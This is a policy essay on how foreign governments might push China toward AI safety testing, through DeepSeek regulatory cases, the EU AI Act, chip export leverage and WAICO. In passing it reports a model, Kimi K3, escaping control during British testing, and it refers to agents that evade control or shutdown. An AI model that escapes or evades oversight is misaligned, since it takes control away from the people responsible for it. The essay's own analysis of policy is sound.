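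The essay's passages on cooperation are more useful to other governments. Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and defends each state's right to regulate AI in its own way. Qing Yuan wants cooperation to begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and does not include loss of control among them. On these terms, China would resist a foreign demand to adopt a particular safety rule. But Qing Yuan also asks researchers to develop and openly share tools for identifying AI risks and tracing software flaws. A foreign government that offered Chinese laboratories a good test for agents that evade control would be acting on this recommendation.

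### Whether the new language has produced new rules

*Qiushi* reflects the Party's thinking rather than a regulator's, so the more important question is how long China usually takes to turn concern into law. The dates in Sheehan's history of the earlier regulations allow a rough comparison.

| Problem | Early public sign of concern | Instruction from the leadership | Draft rule | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
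| News chosen by algorithms | December 2016 | December 2020 | August 2021 | December 2021 |
| Deepfakes | February 2019 | December 2020 | January 2022 | November 2022 |
| Algorithms that schedule delivery workers | September 2020 | July 2021 | August 2021 | December 2021 |
| Loss of control of AI | 2021 | July 2024, in general terms | No known binding test | No known binding test |

Final rules on algorithms came about one year after the leadership's instruction, and final rules on deepfakes came about two years after. The Party called for an AI safety supervision system in 2024, more than two years ago, so by comparison a rule on loss of control is late. But the 2024 instruction was vague, and the Party took four years to go from first attacking news algorithms to issuing a formal instruction.

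In the faster cases, millions of people read about the delivery workers or watched the face-swapped clip, and Sheehan notes that the Cyberspace Administration responds especially quickly to public anger because it monitors and censors online discussion. Chinese readers may find "AI 2027" alarming, but no comparable outcry has forced officials to answer for a model that escaped control. The rules on AI companions suggest that a foreign incident can sometimes take the place of a domestic one. If an escape like Kimi K3's at Britain's AI Security Institute harmed somebody, a well-documented account from the British testers could have more effect in Beijing than another declaration.

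Concern for economic growth is the other obstacle. Protecting delivery workers slowed two large companies somewhat, while a strict test for frontier models could hold back an industry that the leadership is counting on. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Colville (2024) thought Chinese attitudes might be at a turning point. Two years later, development still has the same priority, although the official vocabulary has changed a great deal.

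The safety camp can draw some support from the Party's own ideology. The leadership turned against Toutiao because an algorithm was making decisions that no person had to answer for. An AI agent that ignores instructions is a more serious version of that problem, and a Chinese scholar could make this argument without citing any foreigner.

Officials might also change policy without a new law by adding loss of control to the registry's checks. They added earlier requirements in two steps, first asking companies about them informally and later including a test in a technical standard. Foreign governments that want to know whether their scientists are having any effect should therefore read the drafts of these standards and check which foreign methods the Chinese testers have borrowed.

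## What foreign market rules have made Chinese AI companies do

Foreign governments can also make demands of Chinese AI companies directly, since a developer that wants users in South Korea or Italy has to deal with the regulators there. DeepSeek is the best test so far. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) recounts how data protection authorities in South Korea and more than ten EU countries began investigations after the Hangzhou company released its R1 model in January 2025. Some regulators got DeepSeek to change its service. But they were concerned with privacy and misleading answers, which have little to do with whether a model can help build a weapon or escape human control.

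### The Brussels effect

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a "Brussels effect", the EU's power to set rules for companies worldwide simply because its market is too big to give up. The standard example is its data protection law, the GDPR. Many multinationals extended their European compliance to other regions, and many governments then wrote similar laws, as Mok explains in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*

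In Bradford's account, the effect has two steps. First, companies follow the EU rule everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two. Second, having paid to comply, they have a reason to ask their own governments to impose the same rule on competitors that sell only at home, which is the step that could change Chinese policy.

The first step fails if a company can cheaply follow the rule in Europe alone. Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute over whether AI companies can do this, and Christoph (2026) argues that they mostly can. Under the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store data and record consent, and had no reason to keep a weaker set for everyone else. With AI, the expensive part is the trained model, which can be identical in every market, so a company can give European customers full risk assessments and other customers very little. Christoph makes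 an exception for frontier models, where the EU might require changes to the model itself if it specifies them early enough.

Iradukunda (2025) thinks the EU already influences AI safety beyond its borders, because companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI will follow it everywhere. The Code's safety measures apply to the model, and customising a model for each market would be expensive. But this reasoning only covers companies that sign, and some safeguards sit outside the model. A developer could filter questions about pathogens for users in one country but not in another without retraining the model.

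### South Korea

DeepSeek released its app worldwide on 15 January 2025. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission soon objected that the app was sending data to a company affiliated with ByteDance, and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service until it complied with Korean law. DeepSeek agreed, and from 15 February new users could not download the app from South Korean app stores, though existing users could keep using it. Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reports that officials knew of no other country where DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service.

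Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek made several changes before the investigation ended. In March it let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, and submitted a new privacy policy. In April it stopped sending the full text of prompts to the ByteDance affiliate. It also added age checks and removed a clause about recording how people type, something it said it had never done in any country.

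The commission published its findings on 24 April. It recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already transferred, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. If DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would count as an enforceable order, and it would have to report on its progress within 60 days. DeepSeek accepted some of them and reopened downloads on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

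DeepSeek had reason to think that refusing would be worse for it than complying. In July 2024 the commission had fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won, roughly $1.4 million, for failing to disclose that it passed customers' details to sellers abroad. In a case about the payment service Kakao Pay, the commission ordered the deletion of an AI model because data had been illegally transferred to China, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. Such an order might trouble a large developer that would hardly notice a fine the size of AliExpress's.

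### Italy's two regulators

Italy's data protection authority acted faster but achieved less. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

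The authority did not accept this, because the website still worked and registered users could log in. Its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025), prohibited DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. Disobeying the order can lead to criminal penalties and GDPR fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. DeepSeek appointed an EU representative in late May, as the GDPR requires, but Christakis and Raj found that the ban was still in force a year after the order.

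Italy's data protection authority had also banned ChatGPT, in March 2023. OpenAI wanted to be in Italy, so it improved its privacy notices, let users opt out of having their data used for training, and was back within weeks. The authority used the same law against DeepSeek, which had just told it that it did not want to be in Italy.

Italy's consumer authority won more cooperation from DeepSeek with a narrower demand. It opened a case in April 2025 because DeepSeek did too little to warn users about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models produce. The only warning was a short note in English that answers were "for reference only". DeepSeek did not respond to the authority's first letter, so the authority published the notice in its bulletin in June. DeepSeek asked to see the file in August, attended a hearing in September, and offered a set of commitments.

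The Italian Competition Authority (2025) made these commitments binding in December and closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek had 90 days to translate its terms of use into Italian and display permanent warnings that answers may be inaccurate. The authority could fine it between €10,000 and €10 million if it failed, and suspend its business for up to 30 days if it failed repeatedly. The warnings were in place by April 2026. The authority had not singled out a Chinese company, since the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced similar commitments that month from France's Mistral and a chatbot service called NOVA AI.

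In the two Italian cases, one authority was improving the terms of a DeepSeek service that another had tried to stop. The service apparently still worked in Italy. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months into the ban on processing Italians' data, the consumer authority's staff asked DeepSeek's chatbot in Italian how it was, and it replied.

One of DeepSeek's commitments was to reduce its model's hallucinations by filtering out poor training data, training on specially written questions and answers, and penalising invented answers. The consumer authority considered this particularly important. But DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the form in which it set out its commitments, describes much of the work as already done and sets no target for how often the model may hallucinate. The authority would therefore struggle to tell whether Italy's intervention had changed the model at all.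 A regulator that wanted a safer model would have to specify a test and the score the model must reach.

### How far the changes reached

DeepSeek made these changes in direct response to named regulators, so their cause is unusually clear. Whether the changes helped anyone in other countries depends on how the company carried them out.

| What DeepSeek changed or promised | Where the change applied |
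|---|---|
| Pause in new downloads | South Korea |
| Privacy policy in Korean | South Korea |
| Option to refuse training on prompts | South Korea; unclear elsewhere |
| No more full prompts to the ByteDance affiliate | South Korea; unclear elsewhere |
| Clause on typing patterns removed | Probably everywhere |
| App removed from app stores | Italy |
| Terms of use in Italian | Users with an Italian internet address |
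| New warnings about inaccurate answers | Anyone writing in Italian, in any country |
| Fewer hallucinations | Everywhere, if it happened |

Most of the changes DeepSeek made for a particular regulator applied only in that country or only in its language. The new warning appears for an Italian speaker in Switzerland but apparently not for someone in Milan who writes in English. This fits Christoph's prediction much better than the Brussels effect. The consumer authority believed that the Italian terms would be the first national customisation of DeepSeek's website anywhere. The company therefore had little experience of dividing its service by country, but still found it easy enough to promise within 90 days.

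DeepSeek could also do without Western users. Christakis and Raj report that its downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, while its market share in the West stayed low. They cite Microsoft research that put its share at 89% in China, 43% in Russia and between 11% and 18% in parts of Africa. They conclude that European regulators overestimated how much a company would do to keep access to rich markets.

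European pressure on DeepSeek may leave Europe more dependent on American AI. Many governments, including those of Australia, Taiwan and Canada, went further and banned DeepSeek from official devices, partly for fear that Chinese intelligence services could obtain government data. These bans may well protect government secrets, but they give DeepSeek little reason to improve, because it would remain a Chinese company even with a better privacy policy.

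### What the EU can require of Chinese developers

Among middle powers' laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the dangers that these cases left out. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

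The Code of Practice explains how to do this. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A Chinese company that signed the code would therefore be promising to run tests that China's binding rules do not appear to require.

The large Chinese developers had not signed the EU code of practice by early 2026. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Meta among the non-signatories. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way. Signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of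 practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, but these benefits do not seem to have persuaded the large Chinese developers so far.

Under the Act's timetable, the duties on developers began in August 2025 and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. As of December 2026, the Commission can demand documents from Alibaba or DeepSeek, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

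R1 might escape the stricter duties even then. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations to train a model. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, has 37 billion parameters active at a time and that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

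$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

That is about a third of the threshold, so the model that prompted all these investigations would not have triggered the presumption. Newer Chinese models have probably used more compute, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model if it is capable enough.

Fines can also be hard to collect. DeepSeek told the Italian consumer authority that it had no offices outside China. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China (*Annual Report 2025*), but TikTok has an Irish subsidiary and a large European business to protect. Alibaba, which runs cloud data centres in Germany, has more to lose than DeepSeek.

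### Downloadable weights

The AI Act exempts developers from most of the technical documentation if they release an open-weight model under a free and open licence. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so the most dangerous open models formally have the same duties as closed ones.

A regulator has much less control over a model's weights than over an app. The South Korean commission could suspend downloads and require fixes because DeepSeek was running the service and receiving the data. If a Korean company downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers, its prompts need not go to China. Asia Business Daily reported that the commission's chair, Goh Hak-su, called companies' use of open-source models "something to be encouraged", though he wanted officials to watch for security problems.

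The reverse is true for catastrophic risk. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can download the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. The Commission could order DeepSeek to recall a model, but that would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore much more valuable than any penalty afterwards, and it depends on the developer caring about the European market before it publishes the model.

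A developer can also exclude Europe through its licence terms. Tencent released several of its Hunyuan models under licences that did not apply in the EU, and some of those licences also excluded Britain and South Korea. The Commission's guidelines partly close this gap. If the original developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for sale there takes on the developer's duties. This puts pressure on the European business rather than on Tencent.

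Regulators can instead target the companies that distribute Chinese AI models and apps. Berlin's data protection authority sent notices about DeepSeek to Apple and Google under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. An authority could try the same with websites that host model weights, but this would inconvenience ordinary users more than determined ones.

### From company concessions to Chinese policy

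No Chinese rule appears to have come from any of DeepSeek's concessions, and there was little reason to expect one. Bradford's second step requires a company that has spent heavily to comply abroad and wants its domestic rivals to bear the same cost. Displaying a warning in Italian costs DeepSeek almost nothing, so it gains nothing by asking the Cyberspace Administration to make Baidu display a warning too.

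European law has also influenced Chinese legislation more directly, since Chinese legislators could read the GDPR for themselves without a Chinese company having to comply with it first. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 resembles the GDPR in several ways. It covers foreign companies that serve people in China and requires them to appoint a representative there. DeepSeek at first neglected the equivalent duty in Europe. Privacy law also suited Beijing, which wanted more control over its own technology companies. Beijing would be less likely to adopt a European safety test, because it might slow those companies down.

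The AI Act could still produce the kind of cost Bradford describes. If the Commission made Alibaba test each new model for loss of control before releasing it in Europe, Alibaba would be paying for a test that a rival selling only in China could skip. It might then ask TC260 to put the test into a national standard. It might also release its best models in Europe a year late, or not at all.

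## Whether chip supplies and trade give leverage over Beijing

DeepSeek could tell an Italian regulator that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, but it would find it much harder to do without advanced chips, whose production depends on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The governments of these countries might therefore be able to ask Beijing for larger concessions than a translated warning. Their leverage depends on how quickly China replaces its foreign supplies and how far Washington lets its allies decide what to sell.

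### From lithography machine to AI chip

To make chips, a factory coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and then uses a lithography machine to project the circuit pattern onto it. Other machines etch the pattern, and the factory repeats the process for each layer. Japanese companies supply most of the photoresist, and Tokyo Electron is a leading maker of the machines that apply it. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. It also makes older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, as do Nikon and Canon in Japan.

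The factory makes logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. TSMC in Taiwan makes them for Nvidia, the American company that leads the market in AI chips. Each die then goes into a package next to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply the die with data fast enough to keep it working. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of this memory, and the American company Micron is the other large supplier.

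The table shows China's position at each stage in late 2026. It uses figures from the research group Epoch AI and from IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

| Stage | Main suppliers outside China | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (100% of the market) | No official deliveries; its own machines unlikely before 2030 |
| DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Over 300 ASML systems, which ASML still services |
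| Coating machines and materials | Tokyo Electron and other Japanese companies | Building its own toolmakers |
| Fabrication of logic dies | TSMC | SMIC, with about half of TSMC's transistor density |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 |

Whether China has an EUV machine is disputed. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed one could be operating there, but ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

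### How far China has replaced foreign supplies

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI compares its output with Nvidia's in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 equal about 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. Huawei therefore produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, although Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies also make AI chips.

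Even that output depends partly on foreign memory. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese companies can make, and 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The remaining 510,000 use foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. These include many of Huawei's more powerful chips, so they provide roughly 40% of the year's computing power. Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks of this memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

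Huawei also stockpiled logic dies. According to a SemiAnalysis estimate reported by The Decoder, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of them from TSMC by getting around export controls. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can replace TSMC as a supplier, but its dies are less advanced. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at that level until at least the end of the decade.

One of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, illustrates this dependence. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the site could use, and from that how many chips it held. Their estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central figure is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's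 Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They estimate that nearly all the chips at Horinger are Chinese-designed Ascend 910Cs. When analysts took a 910C apart, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Horinger is therefore weak evidence of what China could build without Taiwan and South Korea.

DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is better evidence of substitution. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Answering users' requests in this way is easier than training a new model. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete the run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect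 DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, cites a *South China Morning Post* report that puts the amount at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, foreign data centres give China more computing power than Huawei's whole output for the year. Chinese companies cannot stockpile rented computing power, so a host country could cut it off within days.

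### How allied governments have used their controls

The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In 2023, under American pressure, it also began to control exports of some DUV machines, and it decides on licences case by case. Since July 2023, Japan has required licences to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, without naming China as the target. South Korea has mostly tried to protect its companies from American rules, and won waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China. The United States made the decision to ban sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, although the ban mainly affected Korean products.

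The MATCH Act, an April 2026 bill in the US Congress, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they refused, Washington would apply its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. The bill would also bar ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own.

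By June, Dutch ministers were lobbying against the bill in Washington (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected, saying that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. As of 5 December, American lawmakers were trying to pass the bill before the end-of-year recess by including it in the annual defence bill (葉, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026).

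The Dutch government has a large commercial interest in this dispute. China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025 and should provide about 20% in 2026, which makes a quarrel with Beijing somewhat less expensive than it would have been a year ago. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15%.

Dutch and EU officials have publicly objected to the bill by citing sovereignty, ASML's sales and the risk of speeding up China's own toolmakers. These concerns are separate from how Chinese laboratories test their models, and a government that tied a licence to that testing would be using export controls for a different purpose.

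### Slowing a rival and bargaining with it

An export control meant for bargaining has to come with a condition. Beijing must know what to do, and believe that supply will resume if it complies and stay cut off if it doesn't. A control meant to slow China down needs no condition, because it leaves China with fewer chips even if Beijing doesn't change its policy. The Dutch ban on EUV machines is well suited to slowing China, but it has little bargaining value if Beijing thinks it will never end.

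Bargaining also gives the other side time to prepare. Chinese companies stockpiled their 10 million stacks of memory before the American controls took effect. The coercive coalition plan would give them the same opportunity, because its members would publish their penalties in advance.

Slowing China may not make anyone much safer either. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second. If the chips at Horinger ran at a third of their theoretical speed, a model at California's frontier threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would take

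$$\frac{10^{26}}{81{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about six weeks. With Cottier and Bye's lowest estimate for the site, it would take about three months. This assumes that the whole site could work on one model, which DeepSeek's failed training run makes doubtful. But a country with 4% of Nvidia's output can still train models that other governments would want somebody to test. Export controls affect how many such models China can train and how many people can use them, and they have no effect on whether a developer checks for loss of control.

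The two aims also conflict somewhat, because an ally that offers China more chips in return for safety tests gives up part of the delay that the controls provide. Someone who thinks the delay is worth more than any test Beijing would accept should oppose the deal. But if Chinese developers will reach dangerous capabilities within a year or two anyway, the test is probably worth more.

### How China can retaliate

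China also uses export controls to bargain. It mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them. In April 2025 it began to require licences to export seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October it added five more and extended its rules to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, copying a method the United States uses for chips.

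Beijing suspended the October rules for a year after talks with the United States. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension ran out, Beijing extended it by only two months. The April licences stayed in force throughout. Later that month, Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). These short extensions maintain the threat of restrictions and give the United States a reason to avoid provoking Beijing before the next deadline.

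China suspended rare-earth export controls under a deal between Xi and Trump, so European carmakers benefit from a truce their governments did not negotiate. They could also lose their supply if Washington and Beijing quarrel.

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, shows how quickly China can respond to a single middle power. The Chinese company Wingtech had bought Nexperia several years earlier. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency supply law, the Goods Availability Act, to give itself the power to block the company's decisions. In *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the government cited "serious governance shortcomings" and the risk that Europe would lose important technology. An Amsterdam court then removed Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng.

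China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's main Chinese site, which makes around 50 billion chips a year, DutchNews.nl (2025) reported. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers in several countries faced stoppages within weeks. In early November China allowed chip exports for civilian manufacturers, and on 19 November the Dutch minister, Vincent Karremans, suspended the order. He called China's measures "a show of goodwill" in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

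Beijing did not get everything it wanted. The court's ruling stayed in force after the minister backed down, and in November 2026 the court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports that Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026. A Chinese court, meanwhile, froze about $315 million of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company. Still, the Dutch government gave up its own measure about six weeks after announcing it, and cheap chips were enough to force that reversal. A minister considering a threat to China's AI industry has to expect retaliation that affects car factories.

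### An offer the Netherlands could make

Servicing for chipmaking machines is probably the best supply to bargain with. Chinese memory makers have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take a long time to hurt them. But they need ASML's engineers to keep maintaining the machines. IO+ reports that without this maintenance, Chinese factories would produce fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months.

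Suppose the Dutch government offered to guarantee two years of maintenance and spare parts for the DUV machines at specified Chinese factories. In return, Chinese regulators would add tests for loss of control and for help with weapons to the security assessment that models must already pass before launch. Developers would have to publish a summary of the results. The guarantee would be renewable, so both sides would keep a reason to comply.

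An offer of memory would tempt Beijing more than an offer of maintenance, but it would also be more dangerous, because maintenance mostly preserves capacity that China already has. The 10 million stockpiled memory stacks were enough for one to two million Huawei chips, so a million more would supply 100,000 to 200,000 chips, enough for roughly one or two more sites like Horinger.

The Dutch government could check part of the bargain remotely, because the new tests would appear in a public standard. It could also count how many Chinese models came out with published test results, which very few do now. A testing institute in Singapore could repeat a sample of the tests on open-weight models. Nobody outside China could check a model that a company used only internally. Chinese regulators might also write tests that every model passes, so the two governments would have to agree on the tests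 before the guarantee began.

Several parties could block the deal:

- **Washington** could forbid the servicing through the MATCH Act or its existing rule on foreign products. Beijing would then have paid for a guarantee that the Dutch could not honour.
- **Chinese regulators** might see no benefit for themselves. The Cyberspace Administration would have to impose the tests, while the gains would go to chip factories and the industry ministry. The leadership might also refuse to let a foreign government put a price on its domestic rules.
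- **ASML** would dislike any arrangement that made its maintenance contracts depend on what DeepSeek publishes.
- **Germany and France** are helping the Dutch to oppose the American bill, and they have carmakers that remember Nexperia.

China also already gets this maintenance, so the Dutch would only be offering protection against a future interruption, and the most likely cause of one is an American law. If the Dutch themselves threatened to stop servicing the machines, the offer would become an ultimatum, and Beijing has already shown how it responds to ultimatums. An unwritten deal is more likely to work. Chinese regulators could adopt the tests as their own idea, and the Dutch could renew the licences without giving a reason. But neither side could then complain openly if the other stopped.

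### What allies can do without Washington

An American ally can tighten its chip controls on its own, but it usually needs Washington's cooperation to relax them. If South Korea licensed memory sales to Huawei, the American ban would still apply to Samsung and SK Hynix. This is a serious problem for bargaining, because the ally can threaten Beijing with new restrictions but cannot promise to lift existing ones. Washington can also weaken an ally's threat, since it lets Nvidia sell some advanced AI chips to China.

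The remaining leverage comes from supplies that the United States has not yet restricted: maintenance of DUV machines, some equipment and materials, and rented computing power in countries where American rules still allow it. These are valuable enough to support a request for a new test or a regular exchange of test results, but not nearly valuable enough to make Beijing halt its AI programme. Stanford FSI's warning that such leverage may work only once also applies to these supplies.

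How long the leverage lasts depends on the product. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. An offer of Korean memory would therefore lose much of its value within about two years. The Dutch position should last longer, because China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). It could end sooner if the MATCH Act passes. Dassen predicts that the law would speed up China's work on competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in that argument, but Huawei's investment in its own toolmaker also supports his prediction.

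If Congress passes the bill, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and is considering countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). The Dutch government would first need a written American exemption for servicing before it could offer Beijing anything.

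## Who shapes whom in international AI bodies

Beijing also wants other countries' support in international bodies, which they can give or withhold without an American export licence. Xi Jinping presents China as the power that will share AI with the developing world, and he cannot do that convincingly unless developing countries attend and sign up. They could ask for something in return. If thirty governments had refused to join China's new AI organisation until Chinese laboratories tested for loss of control, Beijing would have had to choose between being embarrassed and requiring the tests. The governments that did join seem to have been more interested in training and technology.

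### What WAICO's members signed

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. Eight more signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO is an independent body outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

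The WAICO agreement creates a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to the summary in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Council can set up working groups and admit any outside state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. WAICO's priorities are to build up members' AI skills, match countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and support the UN's work. Safety is a general aim. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says WAICO should help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

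Neither account mentions a duty to test models, report accidents or withhold dangerous model weights. Joining WAICO therefore does not appear to oblige China to do anything new about frontier AI.

Neither account gives a voting rule or a formula for contributions. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, wrote in the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about how WAICO would work or who would fund it. These details will affect how much the other members can do. With one vote per country and a simple majority, 19 of the 37 members could pass a resolution over China's objection. If the Council worked by consensus, any member could block a decision, including China and small states such as Lesotho. Money might matter more than the voting rule. If China pays for most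 of the budget and runs most of the training, small member states will hesitate to embarrass the host. WAICO's principles also include respect for national sovereignty, which Beijing could cite against any motion about its laboratories.

Some descriptions of WAICO are more ambitious. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese open-source research institute, which expects WAICO to coordinate rules on classifying large models by risk, run a fund for training and computing in developing countries, and organise joint responses to cross-border AI attacks. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a regional communications body that includes Russia and Kazakhstan, lists common technical standards, interoperable systems, and support for open-source software. Risk classification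 is the most promising of these functions for AI safety, because it would require deciding whether a model that evades shutdown belongs in the highest class.

### What Xi offered, and who stayed out

*Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Li, 2026) reports several pledges Xi made when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Over five years, China will give developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. It will also create AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including ASEAN, the African Union and the Arab League, and let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. MAZU could save many lives. The training offer is smaller than it sounds, because 1,000 places a year is seven or eight for each of the 130 or so developing countries in the UN's G77 group. None of these pledges concerns how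 Chinese companies build or test their models.

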